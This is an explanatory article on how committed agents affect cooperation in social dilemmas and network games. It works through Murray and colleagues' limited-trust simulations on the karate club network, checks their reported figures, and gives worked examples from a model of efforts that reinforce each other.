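# Committed leaders and cooperation: what happens to a population when a few agents are held to high effort

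## Why cooperation decays and what a committed agent could change

In economics and evolutionary biology, cooperation means bearing a cost so that somebody else gains more than the cost. Groups often cooperate at first, but cooperation then declines as each member finds that doing a little less earns them a little more. One proposed remedy is to add a few *committed agents*, which may be people, firms or software. A committed agent follows a fixed rule of behaviour even when another rule would earn it more. *Ordinary agents* adjust their behaviour in response to their own earnings, their beliefs about others, or what their neighbours do. The hope is that a few agents who never reduce their effort will stop the others from reducing theirs. Whether this works depends a good deal on why the others do less over time, and researchers disagree about that.

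### The donation game

In a *social dilemma* each person does better by not cooperating, and yet everyone would do better if all cooperated. The simplest example is the donation game. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A cooperator pays a cost c, and the partner receives a benefit b, which is larger than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 2 and c = 1, a player's payoffs are these:

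| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 − 1 = 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting yields 2 and cooperating yields 1. If the partner defects, defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −1. Defecting yields 1 more in both cases because the defector avoids the cost of cooperating. A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff given what the others do, so in this game defection is the best response to either action. Two players who follow this reasoning get 0 each, whereas two cooperators would get 1 each.

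The advantage of defecting does not shrink as cooperation spreads. Suppose that cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner b, and that all N players in a population are equally likely to meet. A cooperator then earns c + b/(N − 1) less than a defector (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026, *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*). The small second term arises because a cooperator cannot receive its own donation, so it has one fewer cooperating partner than a defector has. Cooperation gets harder as c approaches b, a case that *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) covers in some detail. With b = 1 and c = 0.95, two cooperators earn 0.05 each, and either could earn 1 by defecting on the other.

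Most experiments with people use a group version, the public goods game. Each of n players may pay into a pot, the experimenter multiplies the pot by a number between 1 and n, and everyone gets an equal share whether they paid or not. In a group of four with a multiplier of 2, each player, including the contributor, gets half a unit for every unit paid in.

### Networks and total welfare

Few people interact with everyone in a population. In a *network game*, each agent's payoff depends on its own action and on the actions of its neighbours, the agents it is linked to. Effort here means whatever an agent contributes at its own cost to benefit others. A committed agent's influence depends on how one agent's switch from low to high effort changes a neighbour's incentive to do the same. In the terms of *When are complements and substitutes dual?* (2026), a game has strategic complements if the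 switch never weakens that incentive, and strategic substitutes if it never strengthens it. The donation game is a borderline case that meets both definitions, because a neighbour's cooperation raises a player's payoff by b but leaves the gain from defecting at c.

*Total welfare* is the sum of all agents' payoffs, including those of committed agents. In the donation game, every act of cooperation adds b − c to it. Nguyen and colleagues also subtract whatever an institution spends on encouraging cooperation. If a payment reaches the cooperator in full, the institution's loss and the cooperator's gain cancel, so the payment affects welfare only by changing behaviour. A subsidy that persuades an agent to stay committed therefore lowers total welfare only by the cost of raising and administering it.

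### How cooperation runs down

People can contribute less once others are contributing enough. *Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) studies goods that neighbours share, such as the results of trying something new, and finds that every social network has an equilibrium in which some contribute and others free ride. *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to benefits that flow one way only. Each player wants a certain amount of the good within reach and contributes nothing if neighbours already supply that amount. With two linked players, one contributes the full amount and the other nothing. With three players in a ring, each benefiting only from the one before, no such division is stable. If the first contributes, the second stops, so the third has to start, and then the first stops. It is an equilibrium for all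 three to contribute half, but Huang and colleagues prove that arrangements of that kind are unstable. Agents that compete to be chosen as partners can also reduce their effort. In the simulations in *Limited-Trust in Social Network Games* (Murray, Garg and Nagi, 2021), agents turn selfish again once their rivals have given up.

Cooperation can also unravel backwards from the end of a game. Suppose two players with the payoffs above know they will play exactly ten rounds. If both cooperate throughout, each earns 10. If one of them instead defects in the tenth round, that player earns 9 + 2 = 11, and the partner has no round left in which to retaliate. Both players can work this out, so both expect defection in round ten. Cooperating in round nine then can't change what happens in round ten, so the same reasoning applies to round nine, and so on back to the first round. People do not reach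 that conclusion immediately, but Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the first defection came gradually earlier over several days of play.

In many evolutionary models, players need no foresight. They compare earnings and tend to copy the strategy of whoever is doing better. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, a player with earnings f copies another with earnings g with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(g − f))), where β sets how strongly the difference in earnings affects copying. With β = 1 and a defector ahead by 1, a cooperator copies the defector about 73% of the time, and a defector copies the cooperator about 27% of the time. When everyone interacts with everyone else, defectors always earn more, so the number of cooperators tends to fall.

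It is unclear how much of the decline among real people these mechanisms explain. Contributions in public goods experiments typically fall, and *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* compares two explanations. Either people start out willing to match what others give and become discouraged when others give less than they expected, or they care mostly about their own earnings and slowly learn what pays. The paper favours the second explanation, as its title indicates. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, followed how people's strategies changed over a repeated anonymous dilemma. A significant fraction of those who began by reciprocating ended up defecting whatever the others did, and hardly anyone changed in the opposite direction. If that is typical, a committed cooperator who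 arrives late will meet people who no longer respond to others' cooperation.

The largest body of field evidence suggests a different explanation, that cooperation decays because people's effort fades. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) analysed five years of group loans in Sierra Leone, with 47,931 payments by 1,589 groups of about five borrowers. If a group failed to repay in full, every member lost access to further credit. The share of each instalment paid on time fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month, then jumped by 4.24 points when a new loan began and staff reminded members of their obligations, although the members and the stakes were largely the same. After each restart, the decline was faster. In interviews, borrowers described growing "relaxed" or "tired of paying", and Sabin and colleagues argue that fading effort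 explains the pattern better than strategy, learning or lack of money.

The loan study differs from a donation game because a borrower who thinks her own payment will decide whether the group gets its next loan has a selfish reason to pay. The result therefore does not settle what happens where defecting is always in a player's self-interest. Still, it complicates the case for committed agents. If cooperation decays because people tire, an agent that never tires has an obvious advantage, but its steadiness would also have to keep other people from tiring, and the loan records provide no evidence on that.

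### Direct and induced effects

Suppose a committed agent cooperates with four neighbours who all defect. It loses c = 1 in each interaction, or 4 in total, while each neighbour gains b = 2, or 8 in total. Total welfare rises by 4(b − c) = 4, even though no other agent has changed its behaviour. This gain is the *direct effect*, what committed agents themselves contribute. The *induced effect* is the change in what ordinary agents do. If one of the four neighbours also has four neighbours and starts cooperating with all of them, it adds another 4.

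A rise in total welfare does not show whether committed agents have led others to cooperate. A gain of 8 might come from one committed agent and one convert, or from two committed agents and no converts. Telling these cases apart requires looking at how ordinary agents behave. Their earnings are misleading, because a defector next to a committed cooperator earns more without cooperating.

The induced effect can also be negative. Suppose the second of Huang and colleagues' two linked players is supplying all that either of them wants. If the first is then committed to supplying the same amount, the second will stop. The total supplied stays the same, but the first player now supplies all of it.

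A committed agent's effect depends heavily on the rule it commits to. An *unconditional cooperator* cooperates with everyone, including defectors. A *reciprocating committed agent* also follows a fixed rule, but it cooperates with cooperators and withholds cooperation from defectors. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* cites earlier theory that a well-meaning reformer's steady cooperation may change little, especially in a large group, and may only benefit the defectors around it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a subtler problem. Where everyone else cooperates only with cooperators, an unconditional cooperator does just as well as they do, so nothing removes it from the population, yet each one raises what a future defector could earn.

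### Four routes to an induced effect

The first route is competition for partners. Where agents choose whom to deal with, a reliably generous agent attracts offers, and its rivals must match it or lose business. Even an unconditional cooperator could have this effect, because other agents' choice of partners rewards cooperation even though its own rule does not. The effect depends on partners being scarce enough that agents compete for them. In the trading network of Murray and colleagues, this kind of competition pushes self-interested agents towards trustworthy behaviour.

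A committed agent can also change its neighbours' best response, but in the donation game only if it reciprocates. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems to steer cooperation* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) models reciprocating bots, from which a cooperator gets b − c and a defector gets 0. For example, let b = 2 and c = 1 for an ordinary agent that must treat its four neighbours alike. Cooperating costs it 4 in total, and each reciprocating neighbour gives it 2 only if it cooperates. With two such neighbours it does equally well either way, and with three its best response is to cooperate. In general, the share of reciprocators among its neighbours must exceed c/b. Unconditional cooperators give it 2 whatever it does, so defection remains its best response however many of them it has as neighbours.

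Fu and colleagues separate imitation from the effect on payoffs. In their basic model ordinary agents copy only one another, and an extension lets them copy the bots as well. If people copy success, they have little reason to copy an unconditional cooperator. An agent with four defecting neighbours earns −4 while each neighbour earns 2 from it, and under the copying rule above, with β = 1, a neighbour would adopt its behaviour about once in 400 comparisons. People follow good examples more readily than that. Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, pooled experiments in which one group member contributes first, and found that followers gave on average about 79% of what the leader gave. This average doesn't distinguish copying from returning a favour.

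The last route is through players' beliefs about whom they are likely to meet. Suppose a player in the ten-round game believes that with probability q the partner will cooperate until somebody defects on it and then retaliate, and that otherwise the partner will always defect. Defecting from the start earns 2 against the retaliator and 0 against the defector. Cooperating until the partner defects, and in any case defecting in round ten, earns 11 against the retaliator and −1 against the defector. This second plan is better when 11q − (1 − q) is more than 2q, or when q is above 0.1. Kreps and colleagues proved a far more general result of this kind, which Mao and colleagues took as the starting point for their experiment. A few committed reciprocators could thus keep many selfish players cooperating for most of a game, though not in the last round, provided the selfish players expect to meet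 them often enough.

### Two meanings of "leader"

Writers sometimes call committed agents leaders, but the word already had another meaning in game theory. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, the leader commits to a strategy first and the follower then chooses a best response. This leader acts in its own interest. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026), for instance, it seeks the commitment that maximises its own expected payoff. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved for a broad class of games that leading gives a player at least as high a payoff as playing simultaneously.

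Moving first does not help cooperation in a donation game played once. The follower defects whatever the leader does, so a self-interested leader compares −1 with 0 and defects too. If the leader could commit to copying the follower's move, the follower would get 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Both would then cooperate, and the leader would gain from the commitment. An unconditional cooperator loses 1 when the follower defects, so someone may have to pay it to keep cooperating.

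Murray and colleagues use "leader" in two senses, for whoever proposes a game and for the agents they hold at high trust throughout. Eichenseer's leaders also move first, but they lack a Stackelberg leader's advantage. Because followers match them imperfectly, leaders gain less than followers do, and only a small proportion of group members are willing to lead.

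## Simulation: five agents held at full trust in a network of 34

Murray and colleagues simulated competition for partners in several networks. In one run, on a network of 34 agents, generosity rose and collapsed in a regular cycle. When they fixed five agents at the highest level, many of the others stopped falling back and the average payoff rose by 1.3%. They infer that subsidising a few well-chosen agents can make a whole network more trustworthy. How far that inference holds depends on what caused the collapses, which was a rule about ties.

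### The trust level

An agent's *trust level*, written δ (delta), is the most it will give up in one interaction to raise the joint payoff. Suppose an agent can choose between an outcome that gives it 3 and its partner 4, and one that gives it 4 and its partner 2. A purely selfish agent takes the second. The first gives the pair 7 instead of 6 but gives the agent 1 less, so an agent with a trust level of 1 or more takes the first.

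An agent's limited-trust best response is the action with the highest joint payoff among those that earn it at most δ less than acting selfishly would. Players are in a *limited-trust equilibrium* when each is making a limited-trust best response to the others. Murray, Garg and Nagi (2021) proved in *Limited-trust equilibria* that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if all trust levels are above zero.

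In a public goods game with groups of four and a multiplier of 2, a contributor loses half a unit for each unit contributed. An agent with a trust level of 3 therefore contributes 6 units, if it has them, whatever the other three do. In the donation game with a cost of 1, any agent with a trust level of at least 1 cooperates unconditionally. The rule does not make agents treat selfish partners worse than generous ones.

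The limit is a fixed amount, so an agent that would give up €1 for somebody else to gain €2 may refuse to give up €100 for them to gain €200. In models of altruism that put a constant weight on other people's payoffs, the agent would accept both or refuse both.

Mutual trust usually benefits both players. In that first paper, Murray and colleagues generated games with random payoffs and gave both players the same modest trust level. Each player gained about δ per game over the best ordinary equilibrium, because for every game in which it gave up δ, it gained 3δ in another. The gain was about a third smaller when payoffs were spread evenly between 0 and 10. They also left out games whose ordinary equilibrium was already the best outcome for the pair, so the average over all games would be lower. Trust sometimes backfires, as in their example of two drivers at an intersection too narrow for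 both to turn, each of whom keeps waving the other through.

Other researchers have since used the idea with fixed trust levels. Leon, Etesami and Nagi (2022), in *Limited-Trust in Diffusion of Competing Alternatives over Social Networks*, studied agents who benefit from using the same product as their neighbours. Selfish agents could all end up with the worse product because it was the safer choice. Agents with some trust either moved to the better product or drifted to the worse one more slowly. A selfish agent would seem to have no reason to raise its own trust level, though.

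### Why a selfish agent would want to be trusted

In the network model, every agent is selfish and sets its own trust level. Each round, it invites up to k of its neighbours to play a game and accepts every invitation it doesn't expect to lose from. Each game has a new payoff table filled with random values. The inviter picks one of two rows, then the invited agent sees the choice and picks one of two columns. The inviter knows the invited agent's trust level, so it can work out how that agent will respond to either row.

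Payoffs in the 34-agent network average 4. Murray and colleagues do not list the average result of a single game, but it follows from their rules. Full trust here means a trust level so high that the limit rarely matters.

| Average payoffs (inviter, invited agent) | Invited agent selfish | Invited agent at full trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inviter selfish | 6.00, 6.00 | 7.94, 4.88 |
| Inviter at full trust | 5.41, 7.81 | 7.09, 7.09 |

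Two selfish agents each get the better of two random draws, which averages 1.5 × 4 = 6.00. Two agents at full trust go to the cell with the largest total and earn an average of 7.09 each. But whatever its partner does, an agent earns less by being trusting, whether it is the inviter or the invited agent. A single game is therefore a social dilemma much like the donation game.

Partner choice can make full trust worthwhile. A selfish inviter earns 7.94 with a trusting partner and 6.00 with a selfish one, so agents invite their most trusting neighbours. Suppose an agent sends two invitations a round, both to agents at full trust. Being fully trusting itself lowers its payoff by 0.85 in each of those games, or 1.7 a round, but each extra invitation it receives adds 7.09. Full trust therefore raises its total payoff if it brings even one extra invitation every four rounds.

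Competition of this kind only moves invitations from one agent to another. Every payoff in the simulations is positive, so agents accept every invitation and send as many as the rules allow. The number of games per round is therefore constant, and total welfare can rise only when partners settle on a better cell of the payoff table.

### One slightly trustworthy agent among seven

A network of seven agents shows the difference between private and total gain. Each agent sends two invitations a round, and payoffs average 2, so a game between selfish agents is worth about 3 to each. Agent 7 has four neighbours. When everyone is selfish, agents pick partners at random, and agent 7 can expect 17/6 (about 2.8) invitations a round.

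If agent 7's trust level rises to 0.01 while everyone else's stays at zero, it becomes a very slightly better partner than any other its neighbours have, so all four invite it every round. It then plays six games a round instead of 4.8, and its payoff rises from 14.338 to 18.025, a gain of more than 25%. Other agents' losses offset almost all of this gain. Agents 2 and 5 lose about 1.4 and 1.6 a round, and the average payoff over all seven agents rises only from 12.012 to 12.014. The average barely changes because an agent that will give up no more than 0.01 adds almost nothing to anyone else's payoff, however often it is invited.

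If all seven agents have a trust level of 2, every agent gets more than when all are selfish, and the average is 14.5% higher, at 13.749. Agent 7 gets 16.531, which is less than it gets as the only trustworthy agent.

Murray and colleagues also varied the trust levels, from 0 for agent 1 to 4 for agent 7, keeping the average at 2. Agent 4, with a trust level of 2, earned 21.064 a round, more than the 18.931 earned by agent 7, the most trusting. Both received invitations from all four of their neighbours, but agent 4's partners were more trusting than agent 7's, and agent 4 gave away less itself. What an agent gains from its trust level depends on whom its neighbours could invite instead. The average payoff was 13.591, so in this small example the group did slightly worse with a few very generous agents among selfish ones than with the same amount of generosity spread evenly.

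### The cycle

The 34-agent network is Zachary's karate club, a standard test case in network research that records which members of a university karate club met outside its classes in the early 1970s. Murray and colleagues let trust levels run from 0 to 30 and started every agent at 0. Each agent sends two invitations a round, except agent 12, which has only one neighbour. After every round, each agent resets its trust to the level that would give it the highest payoff against the levels the others had in that round.

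Over most of the range, raising an agent's trust level either leaves its payoff unchanged or lowers it slightly. At a few points the payoff jumps, because the level has become just high enough to draw an invitation away from another agent.

An inviter often has several neighbours with the same trust level, and Murray and colleagues first had it choose among them at random. The agents then raised their trust to outbid one another until they reached 30, and most stayed there. At any time, one to three agents with few links were near zero. Agent 12's only neighbour has 16 links and two invitations to send, so even at full trust agent 12 can expect an invitation in only one round in eight. Its expected gain from those invitations is about equal to what it would lose by keeping full trust, and its trust mostly stayed low.

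Murray and colleagues then had the inviter break ties by always choosing the lowest-numbered neighbour. Trust levels again rose to 30, slowly at first and then in large jumps. Nobody can go above 30, so the invitations then go to the tied neighbours with the lowest numbers. Agent 34, for example, has 17 neighbours and always invites agents 9 and 10. The other 15 get nothing from it in return for their trust. An agent that loses such ties everywhere is better off selfish, so it drops to 0. Once enough rivals have dropped out, the winners can keep their invitations with much less trust, so they cut their levels too. Soon everyone is back near zero and trust starts to rise again.

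This process resembles an auction that starts over whenever the losing bidders leave, unlike the slow decline of contributions in public goods experiments. Murray and colleagues compare it with experiments in which people displayed generosity until they had secured a partner. Random choice among ties prevents this process because no agent is ever certain to lose or safe enough to relax.

They also proved that when all agents offer equally good games, the game of choosing trust levels has an equilibrium, though agents may randomise in it. The proof assumes that tied invitations are divided evenly, so it does not cover the fixed order. Even if an equilibrium exists, agents that react only to the previous round may not reach it.

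### Five agents held at 30

Murray and colleagues next kept the fixed order but held agents 30 to 34 at a trust level of 30, whatever the others did. They chose these five because agents with high numbers lose ties, so they would otherwise be among the first to drop to 0 and set off the collapse. With the five held at 30, many of the other agents never fell back to near zero, and trust levels were steadier.

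Murray and colleagues do not trace how this works link by link, but the links explain much of it. Agent 34 is a neighbour of agents 30, 31, 32 and 33, so it always has four neighbours at trust level 30. If agent 9 cut its trust level to 29, agent 34 would invite one of those four instead. The other held agents would also pass over an ordinary agent below 30, because each of the five has at least two of the others as neighbours, enough to fill both its places. A held agent will invite an ordinary agent only if that agent is also at 30, where its lower number wins the tie.

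Eighteen of the 29 ordinary agents have at least one held neighbour. If they are all at 30, the ten invitations that the held agents send each round go to eight of them (agents 1, 2, 3, 9, 10, 24, 25 and 27). An invitation from a held agent is worth about 7 a round, so most of these eight have a continuing reason to stay at 30, and other agents that compete with them have to match them. The held agents also keep competing for invitations at full trust, and their influence depends on other agents wanting the invitations that the held agents might otherwise take.

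Within a game, the five agents behave like unconditional cooperators, giving up as much to a selfish partner as to a trusting one. But like all the agents, they invite their most trusting neighbours, so they still reward trust.

Murray and colleagues selected the five for losing ties, but some of them are also unusually well connected. *Karate Club*, a documentation page for the network analysis program NetworkX, lists how many links each member has. Its numbering starts at 0, so agents 30 to 34 are its nodes 29 to 33, which have 4, 4, 6, 12 and 17 links. Agent 34 has the most links in the network, and agent 33 has the third most. The five agents make up 15% of the network, but 36 of its 78 links involve at least one of them.

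There are two possible reasons why holding these agents worked, and the experiment can't separate them. Holding agents 1 to 5 would help to separate them, since all five win ties but only three are hubs. So would holding five agents with two links each. The mechanism described above suggests that position matters a lot. If an inviter has only one held neighbour, that neighbour takes one of the inviter's two places and the rest still compete for the other, which can collapse as before. Five held agents scattered around the edge of the network might therefore have done little. Murray and colleagues leave the choice of which agents to hold for later work.

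### What the gain amounts to

The payoffs from the karate club runs are these:

| Setting | Average payoff per agent per round | Total for 34 agents | Average compared with the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents selfish | 22.792 | 774.9 | −3.743 |
| Fixed order, nobody held (the cycle) | 26.535 | 902.2 | 0 |
| Fixed order, five agents held at 30 | 26.884 | 914.1 | +0.349 |
| Random choice among ties, nobody held | 27.578 | 937.7 | +1.043 |

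Competition for partners accounts for most of the gain. Even with its repeated collapses, the cycle yields 16.4% more than universal selfishness. Holding five agents adds another 1.3%, about a third of what random choice among ties achieves with nobody held. Changing the rule for ties is a more effective way to stop the collapses, and it works without holding any agents.

Holding the five agents at full trust gains the network 11.9 units a round, or 2.4 per held agent. If raising and administering a subsidy used up 2.4 units a round per held agent, it would cancel the gain.

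Murray and colleagues did not model any payment. They fixed the five trust levels and reported the average over all agents but not the five agents' own payoffs, so it is unclear how large a subsidy would have to be. The averages for single games allow a rough guess. Seven of agent 34's neighbours have only two links each, so they invite agent 34 every round however selfish it is. By trusting fully, it loses between 0.7 and 1.1 in each of those games and 0.6 to 0.85 in each of the two games it starts, or roughly 6 to 9 units a round. Agents 31 and 32 have no such guaranteed partners and lose less than 2. The total for all five is between 15 and 23, minus whatever they gain from invitations that their trust attracts. On these estimates, there is still a net welfare gain if raising and administering each unit of subsidy takes less than about half a unit.

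The guess also shows that hubs are the hardest agents to hold at full trust. Murray's doctoral dissertation, *Modeling trustworthy behavior and limiting the impact of selfishness* (2021), describes "diva" behaviour, in which talented or well-connected players find partners easily while remaining mostly or entirely selfish. That did not happen in the karate club with random ties, where the poorly connected agents dropped out, but agent 34 has more to gain than most from trying it.

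It is hard to say how much of the 11.9 gain comes from other agents changing their behaviour. Whatever their trust levels, the five held agents take part in at least 23 of the 67 games played each round. They start ten of these, and neighbours with two links or fewer start the other thirteen. Each of these games is worth about one unit more to the pair when a held agent is at 30 instead of 0. In a round when all five would otherwise have been selfish, their own generosity therefore adds about 23 units even if nobody else changes. If the five would have spent half of the cycle near zero, this direct effect alone could account for the whole gain.

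The evidence for an induced effect therefore comes from the trust levels, which Murray and colleagues plotted over time. The plot averages agents with the same number of links, mixing held and ordinary agents. For instance, two of the six agents with four links are held, so that group's average can never fall below 10. Still, when no agents were held, they all returned to low trust together, but when the five were held, many ordinary agents did not. The induced effect on trust looks real, but its share of the welfare gain is unknown.

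The averages may also be imprecise. Murray and colleagues give no spread for them, but one can be checked against the rules. The 34 agents play 67 games a round, and two selfish agents earn 12 between them per game, so the average payoff with everyone selfish should be about 23.6. The reported figure is 22.792, a shortfall of nearly 0.9, which is more than twice the gain from holding five agents at full trust. For the seven-agent network, the same arithmetic gives 12.0, and the reported figure is 12.012.

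Chance might explain the 1.3% difference between 26.535 and 26.884. The average over a single round of 67 games has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so a short run could easily be off by that much. It takes a few hundred rounds to distinguish the two averages with any confidence. The ranking in the table is plausible because it matches what we would expect from the mechanism, but the size of the difference comes from one set of held agents in one network and could be noticeably different in another run.

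### Networks and rules without a cycle to stop

In the runs described so far, every agent knows every relevant trust level exactly. Murray and colleagues also ran simulations in which agents have to learn these levels. If a partner gives up 1 unit to raise the joint payoff, its trust level must be at least 1. If it declines to give up 3 units when that would have raised the joint payoff, its trust level must be below 3. The observer estimates the trust level as the middle of the remaining range, and neighbours share their impressions. Because reputations take time to catch up with changes in trust, agents reset their trust levels less often, either every 100 rounds or with probability 1/100 after each round.

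In the karate club, these agents climbed to 30 and then moved up and down between 23 and 30. An agent that believed it had discouraged its rivals would try a lower level, the rivals would notice and do the same, and then all of them would go back up. There was no collapse, even with the fixed order for ties. Murray and colleagues think this is probably because two estimates are never exactly equal, so there are no ties to break. But they changed the frequency of resetting at the same time, which may also have helped.

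The average payoff was 27.540 with resets every 100 rounds and 27.747 with random resets, both higher than the 26.884 with five agents held. If every pair always chose the best cell, the average would be about 28.0, so committed agents could add almost nothing. The version with learning, which doesn't need held agents, seems the more realistic of the two because people seldom know exactly how generous their acquaintances are.

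Besides the karate club, the cycle appeared in five other networks when agents had exact knowledge and ties were broken in a fixed order: alliances among 16 tribes in New Guinea, women in the American South who attended the same social events, gift-giving between 22 households in a Papuan village, 70 boys at an Illinois high school and 217 residents of an Australian university hall. Murray and colleagues held no agents in these networks, but they also ran each one with ties broken at random. The difference between the two versions shows how much anyone could hope to gain by stopping the collapses. It ranges from 0.6% in the high school to 2.6% among the tribes, compared with 3.9% in the karate club. So of the six networks, they tried committed agents only in the one where the collapses did the most damage. In the high school the entire loss from the cycle was 0.157 per agent, less than half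 of what the five held agents added in the karate club.

Murray and colleagues simulated the 333-agent network, drawn from Facebook friendships, only with random ties or learned trust levels. About five-sixths of its agents stayed at high trust and the rest near zero, which kept the average at about 25. Murray and colleagues discuss the held agents in one paragraph of a long paper, and the abstract of the 2024 journal version, in *Physical Review E*, mentions neither these agents nor the cycle. The idea of subsidising key agents is best read as a suggestion for further study.

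A committed agent has no influence of this kind in networks where agents do not compete. Murray and colleagues describe a star, in which a central agent has five neighbours with no other links. The centre is everyone's only option, so it never has to earn an invitation. If it can send four invitations or fewer, the outer agents compete for them and stay trustworthy. If it can send five, every outer agent gets one and all trust levels fall to 0, so more opportunities make the agents more selfish. Holding the centre at full trust would make its neighbours better off, but they would still have nothing to compete for.

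The simplest case is a network of two agents, each of which can invite only the other. Both stay selfish, although both would earn more if neither were selfish. Suppose that payoffs average 4, as in the karate club, and that someone holds one of the two at full trust. Each round they play two games, one at each agent's invitation. By the averages above, the held agent earns about 10.3 a round and its partner about 15.8, whereas two selfish agents would earn 12 each. The pair's total rises from 24 to 26, and the whole increase is a direct effect. The partner has no reason to become fully trusting as well, because it would then earn only 14.2.

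## Economic theory: fixed effort, subsidies and total welfare

In the trading network, a held agent's generosity gave its partners no reason to be generous in return. Other agents responded only because they were competing for invitations. In many other settings, one agent's effort makes a neighbour's effort more worthwhile. Students may get more out of studying if their friends study too, and firms that do research together benefit from each other's work. A committed agent can then draw more effort from its neighbours without rewarding or punishing anyone. Economists have a simple model of such settings, which can be used to work out how much the others respond, how much the agent loses by its commitment, and whether the group gains overall.

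### Efforts that reinforce each other

Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, set out the standard model. In its simplest form, agent i chooses an effort a_i and earns

b·a_i − a_i²/2 + β·a_i·(sum of its neighbours' efforts).

The letters have new meanings here. b is the value to an agent of a unit of its own effort when its neighbours make no effort. The term a_i²/2 is the cost of effort, so each extra unit costs more than the last. β (beta) is the amount that each unit of a neighbour's effort adds to the value of a unit of the agent's own.

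One more unit of effort brings the agent b + β·(sum of neighbours' efforts) and costs it about a_i. It stops where the two are equal, so its best response is

a_i = b + β·(sum of neighbours' efforts).

Substituting this into the payoff shows that an agent playing its best response earns half the square of its effort, which shortens the sums below.

An agent's best effort rises with its neighbours' effort if β is positive, falls if β is negative, and does not depend on it if β is zero, as in the donation game. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, showed that a wide range of models, from peer effects to competition between firms, differ mainly in the sign of β and in the limits they put on effort.

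When β is positive, more effort by one agent raises its neighbours' effort, which in turn raises the first agent's effort further. Ballester and colleagues proved that there is exactly one equilibrium if β is smaller than 1 divided by the network's largest eigenvalue, which tends to be larger in networks with more links. For a star in which one central agent is linked to three others that have no other links, the largest eigenvalue is √3, so β has to be below about 0.58. Above that, each round of responses is bigger than the one before and effort grows without end.

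Suppose now that some agents are committed. An ordinary agent's best response has the same form as before, but its committed neighbours' share of the sum is a constant, so it can be grouped with b:

a_i = [b + β·(committed neighbours' efforts)] + β·(ordinary neighbours' efforts).

The ordinary agents therefore play the same game on the network that remains without the committed agents, but each neighbour of a committed agent starts with a higher b. Ballester and colleagues briefly describe this case at the end of their paper, with one agent held at an effort s, and call a positive s a subsidy. Setting s to zero amounts to removing the agent. They were mainly interested in removal because the model can be used to decide which member of a criminal network to arrest.

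### A star with one committed agent

In the star with b = 1 and β = 0.2, if nobody is committed, the centre's effort is 1 + 0.2 × 3 × (outer effort) and each outer agent's effort is 1 + 0.2 × (centre's effort). Substituting the second equation into the first gives centre = 1.6 + 0.12 × centre, so the centre's effort is 1.6/0.88 = 1.82 and each outer agent's is 1.36. Total welfare is half the sum of the squared efforts, or 4.44.

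If the centre is held at 3, each outer agent responds with 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.60 and earns 1.60²/2 = 1.28. The centre isn't playing its best response, so its payoff comes from the full formula: 3 − 4.5 + 0.2 × 3 × 4.8 = 1.38. Total welfare is 3 × 1.28 + 1.38 = 5.22, a rise of 0.78.

If one outer agent is held at an effort of 3 instead, the centre's effort is 1 + 0.2 × (3 + the efforts of the two other outer agents). Solving as before gives 2.17 for the centre and 1.43 for each of the other two. The held agent earns 3 − 4.5 + 0.2 × 3 × 2.17 = −0.20. Total welfare falls to 4.23.

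| | Nobody held | Centre held at 3 | One outer agent held at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre's effort | 1.82 | 3 | 2.17 |
| Effort of each ordinary outer agent | 1.36 | 1.60 | 1.43 |
| Centre's payoff | 1.65 | 1.38 | 2.36 |
| Payoff of each ordinary outer agent | 0.93 | 1.28 | 1.03 |
| Held outer agent's payoff | – | – | −0.20 |
| Total effort | 5.91 | 7.80 | 8.04 |
| Total welfare | 4.44 | 5.22 | 4.23 |

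Total effort is highest in the last column, where welfare is lowest, so choosing the committed agent by total effort would pick the wrong one here. An outer agent needs 1.64 extra units of effort to reach 3, each costing more than the last, and only one neighbour benefits. The centre needs only 1.18 extra units, and three neighbours benefit.

About a third of the welfare gain from holding the centre's effort fixed is a direct effect. If the outer agents had kept their effort at 1.36, welfare would have risen from 4.44 to 4.71. Their extra effort adds the other 0.51, and most of that goes to the centre, which earns more from its own effort when its neighbours work harder.

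The level of the fixed effort matters as well as the agent's position. With the centre held at s, total welfare is 1.5 + 2.2s − 0.32s². It peaks at 5.28 when s is about 3.4 and falls below its starting value when s passes 5.1. Holding an outer agent at about 2 instead of 3 would raise welfare slightly, to 4.63. A small enough push above equilibrium always helps when β is positive, because an agent at its best response loses almost nothing by doing slightly more, while its neighbours gain in proportion to the extra effort.

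### The price of the commitment

The centre earns 1.65 when nobody is held and 1.38 when it is held at 3, so a payment of 0.27 would leave it no worse off than before. That is enough if its decision is irrevocable. If it can change its mind later, it needs 0.54 to stay at 3, because once the outer agents have moved up to 1.60, its best response is 1 + 0.2 × 4.8 = 1.96, which would earn it 1.92. In general, the payment needed to keep an agent from changing its effort is half the square of the gap between the held effort and the best response, here 1.04²/2. For the outer agent held at 3 it is 1.22, more than twice as much.

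A central agent with foresight might accept less than 0.54, since the outer agents would cut their effort once it cut its own. How much less depends on how quickly they would notice and how much the central agent cares about later payoffs.

If the centre could bind itself to an effort level of its choice, it would choose 2.11 and earn 1.68, slightly more than the 1.65 it earns at the start. It is no worse off than at the start for any level up to 2.39, where total welfare is 4.93. So about 60% of the gain from holding the centre at 3 is available without any payment to the centre, provided it has some way to bind itself. It needs one because, even at 2.39, it would do better by cutting back after the others had responded.

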